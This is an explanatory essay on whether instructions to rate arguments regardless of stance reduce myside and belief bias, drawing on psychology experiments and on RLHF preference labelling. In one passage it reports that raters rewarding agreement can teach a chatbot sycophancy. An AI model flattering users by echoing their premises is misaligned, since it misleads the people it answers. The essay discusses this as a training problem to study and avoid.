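# Rater instructions that ask for a judgement of argument quality regardless of stance

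## What raters are asked to separate, and how success is measured

AI companies and researchers who study argument pay people to judge texts, for example by choosing the better of two chatbot answers or rating an argument's strength on a scale. When the text is about a topic like abortion or taxes, the rater usually has an opinion, so some guidelines include a stance-neutral instruction, which is any wording that tells raters to judge a text regardless of whether they agree with its position. Psychologists, computational linguists and AI developers have all written such instructions, and some have tested whether they change the ratings.

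Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should the government give parents vouchers for private schools?" One response argues for vouchers with three reasons, each backed by a figure, and answers the objection that public schools would lose money. The other argues against vouchers with three equally strong reasons and answers the objection that poor families have no way out of a bad school. A rater has to mark one response as better. Since the two are equally good, the rater will most likely choose based on what they already think about vouchers, and the label will then depend on which rater was assigned.

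People tend to approve more of AI answers they agree with. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States for their positions on contested issues, such as school vouchers, and then showed them randomly chosen AI responses, some of which argued for only one side. On an approval scale from 0 to 1, people on the conservative side of an issue gave the conservative text 0.74 on average and the liberal text 0.47. People on the liberal side gave the conservative text 0.48 and the liberal text 0.75. Both groups rated the same pool of texts, so differences in quality cannot explain why their preferences were reversed. The gap of about 0.27 is slightly more than one step on the five-point scale that participants used. But nobody had told them to set their views aside, and a person can reasonably respond to "I approve of this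 AI response" based on whether they agree with the content. The study gives an idea of how large an effect a stance-neutral instruction would have to remove.

A rater's choice can also affect how a chatbot is trained, because developers tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Raters compare AI responses, and each choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses that no rater has seen. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses earn high scores. The reward model normally learns only from the texts and the labels, which don't show whether a rater voted for better reasoning or for vouchers. Shah and colleagues suggest that egocentric bias might lead raters to endorse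 responses that match their own beliefs and worldviews. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related danger. If raters reward responses that agree with a user's premise, the reward model can learn an "agreement is good" rule, which further training may strengthen.

### Stance, quality and two biases

Stance is the position a text takes on a disputed question. Argument quality is how well the reasons given support the conclusion, judged by the criteria stated in the study or guideline. The two voucher responses take different stances but were designed to be equal in quality. The belief effect is the difference in ratings associated with the rater's agreement with the conclusion when argument quality is equal.

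Myside bias means evaluating or producing arguments in a way that favours one's own prior opinion. In *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, Baccini and Hartmann (2022) identify three patterns in the experiments. People overrate arguments for their own side and underrate arguments against it, people who are neutral on an issue tend not to show the bias, and the bias grows with the strength of the conviction. They also argue that the bias can be rational under certain conditions. Its effect on evaluation is disputed, however. Baccini and Hartmann report that the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people can accept a good argument from someone else even when it challenges their own view. If so, raters of other people's texts should show little belief effect to begin with.

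Belief bias means judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises by how believable it is. Psychologists study it mainly with formal logic problems. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give this example: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. Many people accept the argument because its conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the premises allow things other than flowers to have petals. One reason to distinguish belief bias from myside bias is that it can occur when people have no political stake in the conclusion, as in this example. Another is that the rose problem has a logically correct answer, but there is no answer key for judging an essay on vouchers.

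### Helpfulness, reasoning, persuasiveness and accuracy

Guideline writers can mean several things by a good response. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists helpfulness, factuality and safety among the dimensions on which developers depend on human judgement. A response is helpful if it serves the person who asked. A rater who opposes vouchers can still see that a pro-voucher essay helps a student who has to defend vouchers in a debate. When someone asks about vouchers without mentioning such an assignment, raters can start to treat "helpful" as "gave the right answer".

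*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality, using a taxonomy in which an argument is cogent if its premises are worthy of belief, are relevant to the conclusion and give it enough support. A question about reasoning alone is narrower, because raters can judge relevance and support without believing the premises. The simplified definitions in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) require the reasons to be relevant and sufficient "assuming they are true".

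Persuasiveness is an argument's effect on an audience. Romberg and colleagues found that dataset builders were particularly interested in it, probably in part because users of online debate sites already rate how persuasive they find each other's arguments. But these ratings partly measure the audience's prior opinion, since an argument for vouchers can do little to change the mind of someone who already firmly supports them. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that some researchers object to reducing argument quality to persuasion. Even a sound persuasiveness score can be the wrong evidence on whether raters can judge reasoning apart from stance.

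Accuracy is the hardest of the four to separate from belief. In the same simplified definitions, a reason is acceptable if it is "individually believable", which the rater cannot judge by assuming the reason is true. If the pro-voucher response claims that test scores rose in a city after vouchers came in, a rater who doesn't look this up can only compare it with what they already believe about schools, and those beliefs may well have come from the same sources as their opinion of vouchers. Raters therefore cannot fully follow an instruction to ignore their beliefs, because they need some beliefs to check the claim against.

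Research on news headlines gives a rough idea of how much politics can sway raters. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants rated the accuracy of true and false news. People told the two apart well, with a difference of 1.12 standard deviations. In 31 samples, researchers had also varied whether the news suited the rater's politics. This had no statistically significant effect on how well people told true from false (0.08), but they leaned more towards disbelief when the news favoured the other side (0.78). Raters can therefore be good at spotting false news and still mark down what they dislike. Fact-checkers had already established that the false headlines were false, whereas the truth of a political argument's premises is seldom settled in advance.

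Asking raters separate questions does not guarantee that they judge each quality separately. Stray and colleagues had participants rate the same response for approval, bias, fairness and other qualities, and the answers correlated strongly. Participants also found a one-sided response from their own side about as fair as a balanced one, within two percentage points on average.

### A model of the rating

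A simple sum makes it possible to say what an instruction did:

rating = baseline + quality effect + belief effect + instruction effect + (instruction × quality) + (instruction × belief)

The baseline is the average rating without the instruction. The quality effect is how much higher raters score a strong argument than a weak one, and the belief effect is how much higher agreeing raters score an argument than disagreeing raters do. The instruction effect is the change in the average rating when raters receive the instruction. The last two terms measure how much the instruction changes the quality effect and the belief effect. The model extends Trippas and colleagues' model of logic problems, in which the chance that someone calls an argument valid depends on a baseline, logic, belief and the combination of logic and belief.

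An instruction can therefore affect ratings in three ways. It can produce a level shift, raising or lowering all ratings by the same amount. It can improve discrimination, the difference between the ratings a person gives to strong and weak arguments. Or it can shrink the belief effect, and only this is the separation that a stance-neutral instruction is meant to achieve.

The numbers below are invented. Supporters and opponents of vouchers rate a strong and a weak pro-voucher argument from 1 to 7, first with no instruction and then under three different instructions.

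| | Supporters: strong, weak | Opponents: strong, weak | Discrimination | Belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6, 4 | 4.5, 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Instruction that lowers every rating | 5.5, 3.5 | 4, 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Instruction that improves discrimination | 6.5, 3.5 | 5, 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Instruction that shrinks the belief effect | 5.5, 3.5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the model, the uninstructed raters have a baseline of 4.25, a quality effect of 2 and a belief effect of 1.5. The instruction that lowers every rating by 0.5 makes supporters and opponents equally stricter, so the belief effect stays at 1.5. It may still look like a success to someone who sees only supporters becoming stricter with their own side. The instruction in the last row leaves the average at 4.25 but reduces the belief effect by 1 point, bringing the two camps' ratings closer together.

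The differences matter even more for preference labels. If raters compare responses according to these scores, and agreement works the same way for both stances, a level shift changes no labels because both responses in a pair drop by the same amount. When a supporter of vouchers compares a weak response for them with a strong one against, the strong response wins by only 0.5 without an instruction, and a little carelessness could reverse that margin. Better discrimination and a smaller belief effect each widen the margin to 1.5, so this pair can't distinguish them. The pair of equally good responses can, because better discrimination still leaves the supporter's own side ahead by 1.5, while the smaller belief effect cuts the lead to 0.5.

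Researchers have mistaken level shifts for success. Bad News is a browser game that teaches people to recognise misinformation by having them spread some. In early studies players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before, and the researchers took this as evidence that it worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) recount in *Re-examining the bad news game* that a reanalysis by two of them found that, in all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of headlines in general without getting better at telling true from false. Some later experiments did find gains in discrimination, mostly small. Signal detection theory, the statistical framework used in the reanalysis, treats general scepticism and the ability to tell true from false as independent. As *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains, a person can demand more strength from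 every item before saying yes without being any more sensitive to the difference between items. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* raises the further possibility that players changed only how they used the rating scale, not what they thought of the headlines.

Simply adding and subtracting acceptance rates also has a weakness, because it treats a percentage point as meaning the same anywhere on the scale. Trippas and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Evans and colleagues, in which participants accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not the logic was valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. On average, believability raised acceptance by 65 percentage points and validity raised it by 19. These figures also seem to show that people can tell valid from invalid arguments only when the conclusion is unbelievable,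 a pattern psychologists spent decades trying to explain. But when Trippas and colleagues used signal detection methods to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants, they found that believability had no general effect on the ability to tell valid from invalid, although this varied with people's reasoning ability. The earlier pattern may have come from treating all percentage points as equal.

Something similar could happen with a rating from 1 to 7. The gap between supporters' and opponents' ratings has to narrow if an instruction makes everyone generous and most ratings land on 6 or 7, or if cautious raters give everything a 4. A smaller belief effect is therefore convincing only if raters still distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

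### What a valid test needs

Researchers have to record raters' views before the raters read any arguments. A strong argument can change minds, so an opinion stated afterwards may reflect agreement that the argument itself produced. Researchers would then mistake part of the quality effect for a belief effect. The usual design in myside research, as Baccini and Hartmann describe it, avoids this problem by having participants give their opinion on an issue before they rate arguments from both sides. Builders of argument datasets have mostly skipped this step. Of the 103 datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, five included the annotators' stance and three their political views, while 45 had no information about the annotators. Without a record of raters' views, researchers cannot calculate a belief effect, however carefully they instructed raters to be neutral.

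Quality also has to vary independently of stance, with strong and weak arguments on each side. If all the strong texts favour vouchers, supporters will give the same scores whether they rate by agreement or by quality. It is hard to establish which texts are strong because raters disagree so much. Romberg and colleagues measured agreement on a collection of online debate arguments, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For overall quality, experts reached 0.44 and crowd workers 0.14. Researchers can probably distinguish strong texts from weak ones more reliably by weakening some arguments on purpose, for instance by cutting out their evidence, than by relying on earlier scores.

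Finally, a randomly assigned group has to do the same ratings without the instruction. Comparing the same people before and after is not enough, because ratings drift by themselves. In one of the Bad News experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list, the control group also grew more sceptical between the two tests, by 0.55 standard deviations compared with 1.40 among players. The choice of items can also mislead. One study in India found a clear gain in discrimination using one set of headlines before the game and another after it. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, but swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no gain.

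The measure of success is the belief effect among raters who received the instruction minus the belief effect among raters who did not. In the invented example, that is 0.5 minus 1.5, or −1. A small belief effect among instructed raters is weak evidence by itself that the instruction worked, because the other raters might have shown one just as small.

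## Instructions to ignore belief in reasoning tests

Psychologists were telling people to ignore their beliefs in reasoning tests long before anyone hired raters for chatbots. They often used logic problems, which have definite correct answers, unlike ratings of an essay on vouchers. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, which depends only on its form. For example, this syllogism is valid: everything that people smoke is good for their health; people smoke cigarettes; therefore, cigarettes are good for their health. The first premise and the conclusion are false, but nobody can accept both premises and consistently reject the conclusion. Someone who answers that the conclusion doesn't follow has probably judged whether it is true rather than whether the premises imply it.

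Researchers often warn participants not to let their beliefs affect their answers. The instructions for the cigarette problem tell people to suppose that both premises are true, even if they seem false, and to decide only whether the conclusion follows. Any belief bias that participants show after such a warning has persisted despite it. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments in which belief and logic both substantially affected people's answers. The typical mistake was to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, like the one about roses.

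### Stressing that the conclusion must follow

*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two explanations for that mistake. One is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises about petals are consistent with roses being flowers but don't prove it, and someone who thinks consistency is enough will accept the argument. Explaining more clearly what "follows" means should help if the second explanation is right, but much less if the first is, because people who find the conclusion believable don't check the logic.

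Newstead and colleagues had some success reducing belief bias with an instruction that stressed logical necessity, the principle that a conclusion follows only if it has to be true. They then tried to repeat and extend the result in *Debiasing by instruction* (1994). In their first experiment, participants who read the extra explanation of necessity still showed belief bias. The second experiment copied the original condition exactly, including its problems with neutral conclusions, and believability again had a significant effect. The third used a longer instruction that didn't specifically mention necessity, and it significantly reduced the effect of belief. From all the experiments, including the original, they concluded that elaborate instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

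This is a problem for guideline writers, because the wording that named the exact principle people were violating failed twice, while the wording that left it out worked. The psychologists could also say precisely what a correct answer was, which most guideline writers can't. A guideline for essays on vouchers has to rely on vaguer words such as "well supported", and there is no obvious reason why those should work better.

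In experiments on "if … then" statements, people drew fewer conclusions from a statement they disbelieved, whether or not the conclusions were valid. For example, from the statements "if a school accepts vouchers, its test scores rise" and "this school accepts vouchers", it follows that the school's scores rose, but someone who doubts the first statement will hesitate to conclude this. The researchers compared answers with and without an instruction to assume that the premises were true, and the effect of belief was no smaller with the instruction. Raters told to assume that an argument's reasons are true may likewise be unable to do so, even if they agree to.

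Caravona, Macchi and colleagues had more success in a later paper, *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*. They write that earlier attempts often failed, and that the successful ones didn't replicate. They suspected that the problem was how participants understood the task, not their ability to reason. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether an argument is right usually wants to know about the conclusion too. A subtle change to the instructions strongly improved accuracy. Since earlier successes didn't replicate, this result needs an independent replication before anyone builds on it.

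The layout of the task can matter as much as the instruction. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* asked participants to pick the valid one of two syllogisms shown side by side. Two experiments found no belief bias. When the researchers showed only one set of premises at a time, people judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. The side-by-side result may not carry over to AI developers' raters, even though they usually compare two responses. The experiments measured whether believability made people better or worse at finding the valid argument, but a rater comparing a pro-voucher and an anti-voucher response can simply pick the one they agree with.

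### The Argument Evaluation Test

Syllogisms are very unlike the arguments that raters see. In 1997 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the Argument Evaluation Test, which measures how well people judge everyday arguments independently of their opinions. Participants first say how far they agree with a series of positions on public issues. They are then told to set those opinions aside, and they read a short exchange about each position. A fictional man, Dale, states the position and gives a reason, a critic objects, and Dale replies. Participants rate only the strength of Dale's reply, on a four-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong".

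*How to test rationality?*, an online forum discussion of the test, reproduces the last of the test's 23 items. In this item, Dale believes that the government should continue a project to develop a fuel-efficient jet engine because it could save $1.5 billion over ten years. A critic accepts the figure but points out that finishing the project will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that the government has already invested $4 billion and that wasting this money would be foolish. Participants have to assume that both people's figures are correct.

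The reply is weak because the $4 billion is gone whether or not the project continues, and the government would now pay over $2 billion to save $1.5 billion. Dale could have answered that the engine would go on saving fuel after the ten years are up, but he didn't. A participant who likes the project may think of that answer and give Dale credit for it, while one who dislikes the project has no reason to help him. In this way, a participant's opinion can affect a rating even when they are sincerely trying to judge the reasoning.

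The answer key comes from eight experts in philosophy, whose median rating for this item was 1.5, where 1 is "very weak" and 2 is "weak". With eight whole-number ratings, a median of 1.5 means that four experts chose "very weak" and four chose something higher. One participant in the forum discussion objects that the reply is a textbook case of the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of letting money already spent decide what to do next, and that the right answer is 1. The same person complains that two other items contain practically the same argument, yet the experts rated one of them 1 and the other 2. Experts also have opinions about public issues, so if most of the eight leaned the same way on an issue, a participant who shared their politics could look like a better judge of arguments.

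Stanovich and West didn't score people by counting correct answers. For each participant, they fitted an equation to the ratings across all the items:

participant's rating = constant + (a × experts' rating) + (b × participant's agreement with Dale's position)

The first weight, a, measures discrimination, which is how much a person's ratings follow the experts' when agreement is held constant. The second weight, b, measures the person's belief effect, which is how much their ratings follow their own opinions when the experts' rating is held constant. If the variables are standardised, a b of 0.3 means that when the person's agreement with Dale rises by one standard deviation, their rating of his reply rises by 0.3 standard deviations. A perfectly neutral rater would have a b of zero, but so would someone who rated every reply "weak".

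Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, report that prior belief predicted participants' ratings more strongly than argument quality did in the 1997 study, and that a 2012 study by Valerie Thompson and Jonathan Evans found the same pattern. Even where belief is the stronger predictor, that result depends a lot on the choice of items. As Deans-Browne and colleagues note, Stanovich and West wrote arguments that seemed strong or weak to them and had the experts confirm it, rather than varying quality systematically. If most of Dale's replies were middling, an effect of quality would be hard to detect. In a test with some brilliant replies and some absurd ones, about issues that few people care about, quality would probably be the stronger predictor.

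Everyone who takes the test gets the same instruction, so the belief weight can't show how much of the belief effect the instruction removed.

Thompson and Evans redesigned the test and found that, on this and another informal task, the believability of the conclusion strongly influenced how people rated an argument's strength but had a relatively weak influence on the reasons they gave. In *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes*, participants received training on the law of large numbers, which says that bigger samples give more reliable averages, and then judged everyday arguments. Belief bias disappeared from their written justifications but remained in their ratings on a scale. A company that audits its raters by reading their explanations could therefore miss a bias towards the raters' own side in the scores that train the reward model.

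### Rating abortion arguments without an instruction

In studies from 2007 and 2008, Stanovich and West had university students grade arguments without telling them to set their opinions aside. For one set of arguments, the participants read that other students had been thinking aloud about abortion and trying to reason well, and they had to grade that reasoning. The instructions did not mention the participants' own opinions.

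*Myside bias*, an online description of the 2008 task, explains the procedure. The researchers first asked for participants' views on legal abortion, hiding the question among others. Each participant then graded four paragraphs. One contained four arguments against abortion, one contained four in favour, and two contained two for each side. The myside bias score is the grade for the one-sided paragraph on the participant's own side minus the grade for the one on the other side. An opponent of abortion who gives the anti-abortion paragraph a B (3 points) and the pro-abortion paragraph a C (2 points) has a score of 1.

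Experts had judged the paragraphs to be about equal in quality, and the scoring gives some protection if the experts were slightly wrong. If the anti-abortion paragraph was half a point better, opponents' scores would be half a point too high and supporters' scores half a point too low. Averaging the two groups' mean scores cancels the error.

Stanovich and West found a strong myside bias, with similar results for arguments about lowering the drinking age. Participants also preferred one-sided paragraphs to two-sided ones, whichever side they took. This preference is a separate concern for collecting preference labels, because raters with no opinion on an issue could still reward AI responses for leaving out the other side.

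### Does ability help people set beliefs aside?

Neither habit was less common among participants with higher cognitive ability, although people with higher ability tend to show less belief bias on syllogisms. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak tried to explain this difference in 2013. They pointed out that syllogism studies explicitly instruct people to decouple their beliefs from the task, meaning to keep what they believe out of the judgement. Decoupling takes mental effort, which people with higher ability can sustain better once they know they have to. The abortion study gave no sign that this was needed, and participants with higher ability were no more likely than others to realise by themselves that they should hold their opinions back.

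A good deal of evidence suggests that cognitive ability and myside bias are nearly unrelated. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues gave people flawed experiments whose results suited or contradicted their opinions. Participants with higher verbal ability wrote better critiques of both kinds, but verbal ability did not affect how much harsher people were on unwelcome results. When Toplak and Stanovich asked people to write arguments for and against a policy, people produced more for their own side, regardless of ability. Stanovich and West also compared the beliefs of different groups, such as smokers and non-smokers on the dangers of second-hand smoke. They found a myside bias on 15 issues, and it was not smaller in the higher-ability half of the sample on any of them.

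In one question, American participants read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% thought that the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51.4% thought that Germany should ban it. The difference of 27 percentage points was unrelated to ability. But the participants were judging a ban, not an argument. They may have cared more about deaths on American roads, which is a kind of bias but little evidence of how well they judge reasons.

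It is harder to say whether the instruction explains the difference between the two groups of studies, because the tasks differ in other ways too. Syllogisms have correct answers, and people with higher ability are better at working them out, so they have less need to fall back on belief. The quality of an essay on abortion can't be worked out in the same way. The beliefs also differ, since hardly anyone has a personal stake in whether cigarettes are healthy in a logic problem, but people care about abortion and may identify with others who share their view. Any of these differences could produce the same pattern even if the instruction had no effect.

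Thompson and Evans tested the same people on syllogisms and on two informal tasks, one of them their version of the Argument Evaluation Test. A person's belief bias on one task didn't correlate with their belief bias on the others. This suggests that belief bias on syllogisms and belief bias on everyday arguments are at least partly different things. If so, that difference, rather than the instruction, may explain why ability predicts one and not the other.

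The experiments with "if … then" statements give only limited support to the explanation proposed by Stanovich and his colleagues. Participants with higher ability were slightly less influenced by their beliefs, as the explanation predicts, but the effect was small even though the task was formal. The explanation also assumes that belief supplies a first answer, which people then override with effort. *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* reports five experiments in which participants were told to judge conclusions by either validity or believability, and the results went against the predictions of that kind of theory. Ability could still predict belief bias for some other reason, but the proposed mechanism seems less well supported.

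Measurement error might also hide a real benefit of ability. The abortion score is the difference between two grades, so an error in either changes it. Random error shrinks correlations. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation between ability and myside bias were −0.3, and the reliabilities were 0.9 for the ability test and 0.3 for the bias score, researchers would observe about −0.16, which is easy to miss in a small sample. Nearly all the participants were university students, whose narrower range of ability shrinks correlations further. These problems could explain some of the weak results, but a large hidden benefit is unlikely, because Stanovich and his colleagues report that several of the correlations were zero, and the pattern recurs across very different tasks.

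A proper test would hold the task constant by randomly assigning people to grade the same abortion arguments with or without an instruction to set their opinions aside, and would measure everyone's cognitive ability. If Stanovich and his colleagues are right, the instruction should reduce the belief effect more for people with higher ability. If the task is what matters, ability should make about as little difference with the instruction as without it.

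### Choosing raters by ability

An AI company could easily screen raters with a reasoning test, and doing so would probably help. Klaczynski's participants with higher verbal ability were better at finding flaws, so raters with high scores should be better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. But the evidence gives little reason to think that they would favour their own side less, so companies shouldn't treat a high score as evidence of neutrality. Companies that select for ability should still give the instruction, because the 2013 explanation may be right, and able raters would then benefit most from the instruction.

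Screening with syllogisms looks particularly unpromising, because Thompson and Evans found that people who set their beliefs aside on syllogisms don't reliably do so on everyday arguments. A questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, roughly the willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view, may do better. Stanovich and West found that people with higher scores judged argument quality more objectively (1997) and showed less myside bias (2008). Several researchers, including Macpherson and Stanovich (2007), have also linked higher scores to less belief bias on reasoning tasks. However, applicants for a rating job can easily fake their answers, because they can guess which ones the employer wants.

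The most direct approach is to measure each applicant's belief effect with something like the Argument Evaluation Test, but its 23 items are too few to judge one person. If the two predictors are uncorrelated and together explain a fifth of the variation in someone's ratings, the standard error of the belief weight is √(0.8 ÷ 20), or 0.2. An applicant whose true weight is 0.2 could then easily score anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6, from a slight lean against their own side to heavy bias. Halving the standard error would take about 83 items. A company with thousands of raters could still use the short test to compare groups, for instance to check whether raters given a new instruction had a smaller average belief effect than other raters.

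## "Be unbiased" compared with "consider the opposite"

An instruction can give raters a goal, such as being fair, or a step, such as imagining that the evidence had pointed the other way. Psychologists compared the two kinds in 1984. Five years earlier, two of them had helped to show that supporters and opponents of the death penalty judge the same research differently.

### Two studies of the death penalty

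In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions tend to accept welcome evidence at face value and examine unwelcome evidence critically. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Participants saw each study's result, then its method and some criticisms of it, and rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, from −8 to 8.

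Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014. In one version of their materials, one study compares ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair has the death penalty. In eight pairs, that state has the higher murder rate. Critics object that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result, and the researchers reply that they tried another set and found the same pattern in seven out of ten. The other study follows murder rates over time. Both experiments paired each method with results favouring the death penalty for some participants and results against it for others, so a difference in quality between the methods can't explain why the two camps disagreed.

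These are the average ratings of how convincing the studies were:

| | Study that found deterrence | Study that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −1.5 | 0.7 |

In 1979, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.5 points higher than opponents did, and opponents rated the other study 1.9 points higher than supporters did. The average of the two, 2.7 points, is the belief effect. In 2014, supporters gave higher ratings overall, but averaging cancels that out, and the belief effect was about 3.2 points.

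A supporter who already knows of good evidence for deterrence has some reason to find a study against it less convincing. But the belief effect was almost as large when participants rated how well the studies were done (about 2.5 points in 1979 and 3 in 2014). It is harder to justify giving a study's method, such as a comparison of neighbouring states, a lower rating because of the study's result.

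The 1979 study is better known for the claim that reading mixed evidence pushes the two camps further apart. Lord and colleagues based this on participants' own reports of how their views had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often. Guess and Coppock object that the original had no control group. When they randomly varied how many studies people read on each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Among people who started with moderate views, each study that found a deterrent effect raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about the same amount. People can therefore give a study a poor mark and still learn from it. For anyone who collects ratings, however,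 the gap in the marks matters more, and that finding has been replicated. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial bias when people judged essays on two controversial issues.

### Being fair and considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) suggested that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, trying harder to be fair won't help much unless it also brings those possibilities to mind.

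Lord and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 150 participants. The first was about how people take in new evidence on social issues, as in the death penalty study, and the second was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. For example, a person who suspects that a stranger is outgoing might ask mainly about parties and get answers that would make almost anyone seem outgoing. The researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite, both through direct instructions and through materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and compared this with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both experiments.

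The study of neighbouring states shows how this could work. A supporter of the death penalty reads that murder rates were higher with the death penalty in eight of the ten pairs, and objects that ten pairs is a very small sample. The objection is reasonable, so the supporter can feel fair in raising it. But if the study had found lower murder rates in eight of the ten pairs, the supporter might never have thought of the sample size. The bias lies in raising the objection against only one of the two results. Considering the opposite result gives the supporter a chance to notice this, which an instruction to be fair doesn't do.

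The 1984 result is still weak support for a rating guideline. Each experiment had at least two groups, so the groups averaged fewer than 40 people, too few to measure precisely how much better "consider the opposite" worked. The result is also only a comparison, and considering the opposite can do better than an appeal to fairness even if some bias remains or the appeal does some good. Finally, an experiment in which both studies are equally good, like the one in 1979, can't measure how well people tell stronger studies from weaker ones.

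A similar technique has reduced a very different bias called anchoring, the pull that a number has on a later estimate even if the number is irrelevant. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer describe the best-known example in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number that seemed to come from a wheel of fortune, and then asked for their best estimate. People who had seen a high number, such as 65%, estimated 45% on average, and people who had seen a low one, such as 10%, estimated 25%. Mussweiler and colleagues found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by an anchor after listing arguments against it. This supports the idea that people correct a judgement better when they have contrary reasons in mind. But few people have strong feelings about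 an arbitrary number, so the technique may work less well on arguments about abortion.

### Searching for faults

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed a model of how a reader's opinion affects a rating. Reading an argument automatically brings some of the reader's beliefs on the subject to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader judges it more or less as it stands. If it conflicts with them, the reader deliberately searches memory for material that would undermine it, then judges the argument using that material and any more neutral considerations. Readers may weigh everything they have thought of honestly and still be biased, because they have searched for faults only in the arguments they disagree with.

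To test the model, Edwards and Smith asked students for their opinions and, four to six weeks later, had 54 of them rate arguments on seven issues, with one argument for each side of each issue. Each argument consisted of a single reason and a conclusion. One argued that the death penalty should be abolished because it means that innocent people may be sentenced to death.

The stance-neutral instructions were very clear. Participants had to judge how far the conclusion followed from the reason, "NOT whether you think the conclusion is true or false". The instructions included a reminder that agreeing with a conclusion is not the same as finding the argument for it strong. Even so, on five of the seven issues, participants rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. On these issues, the correlations between people's earlier opinions and their ratings ranged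 from 0.38 to 0.78 in size. The bias extended to people with moderate opinions, for whom the correlation was in the predicted direction for all 14 arguments, although it was often too weak to be statistically significant.

Some of this may not be a failure to follow the instruction. The argument that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people may die depends on how bad such a mistake is compared with any good the death penalty does. Someone who thinks the death penalty saves many lives can accept that innocent people may die and sincerely deny that it should therefore be abolished. A one-sentence argument leaves out the premise that would settle this, so readers have to supply it from their own beliefs. Longer arguments that state the premise would test more fairly whether people can follow the instruction.

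The two exceptions were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. Edwards and Smith suggest that participants were less familiar with these issues and so had less motivation to defend their views. Their figures give this explanation only limited support, because participants claimed about as little knowledge of adoption by gay couples (2.50 on a four-point scale, against 2.48 for each exception), yet adoption produced a large belief effect. A company therefore can't assume its raters will be neutral on an issue just because they know little about it.

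The reading times fit the model well. On all seven issues, participants spent longer reading arguments against their own view, and the difference was significant on the same five issues that showed a belief effect. Participants then had three minutes to list whatever came to mind about one conclusion from each issue. On most issues, they listed more thoughts when they disagreed with the conclusion, and most of these thoughts were objections.

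These results count against two other explanations. People may simply have stored more material that favours their own side, or they may search memory for support for their own position whatever argument they are reading. If either explanation were right, people should have about as many thoughts about a welcome argument as about an unwelcome one. But participants listed their thoughts after giving their ratings, so some of the objections may have been justifications for a low rating given for other reasons. The reading times are better evidence, since the computer recorded them before each rating.

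In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith repeated the instruction but gave only the argument about innocent people to 85 students, who all knew roughly the same amount about the death penalty. Supporters again rated the argument much weaker than opponents did, especially if they felt strongly about the issue. Giving raters background reading so that they all know the same facts would probably leave much of the belief effect in place.

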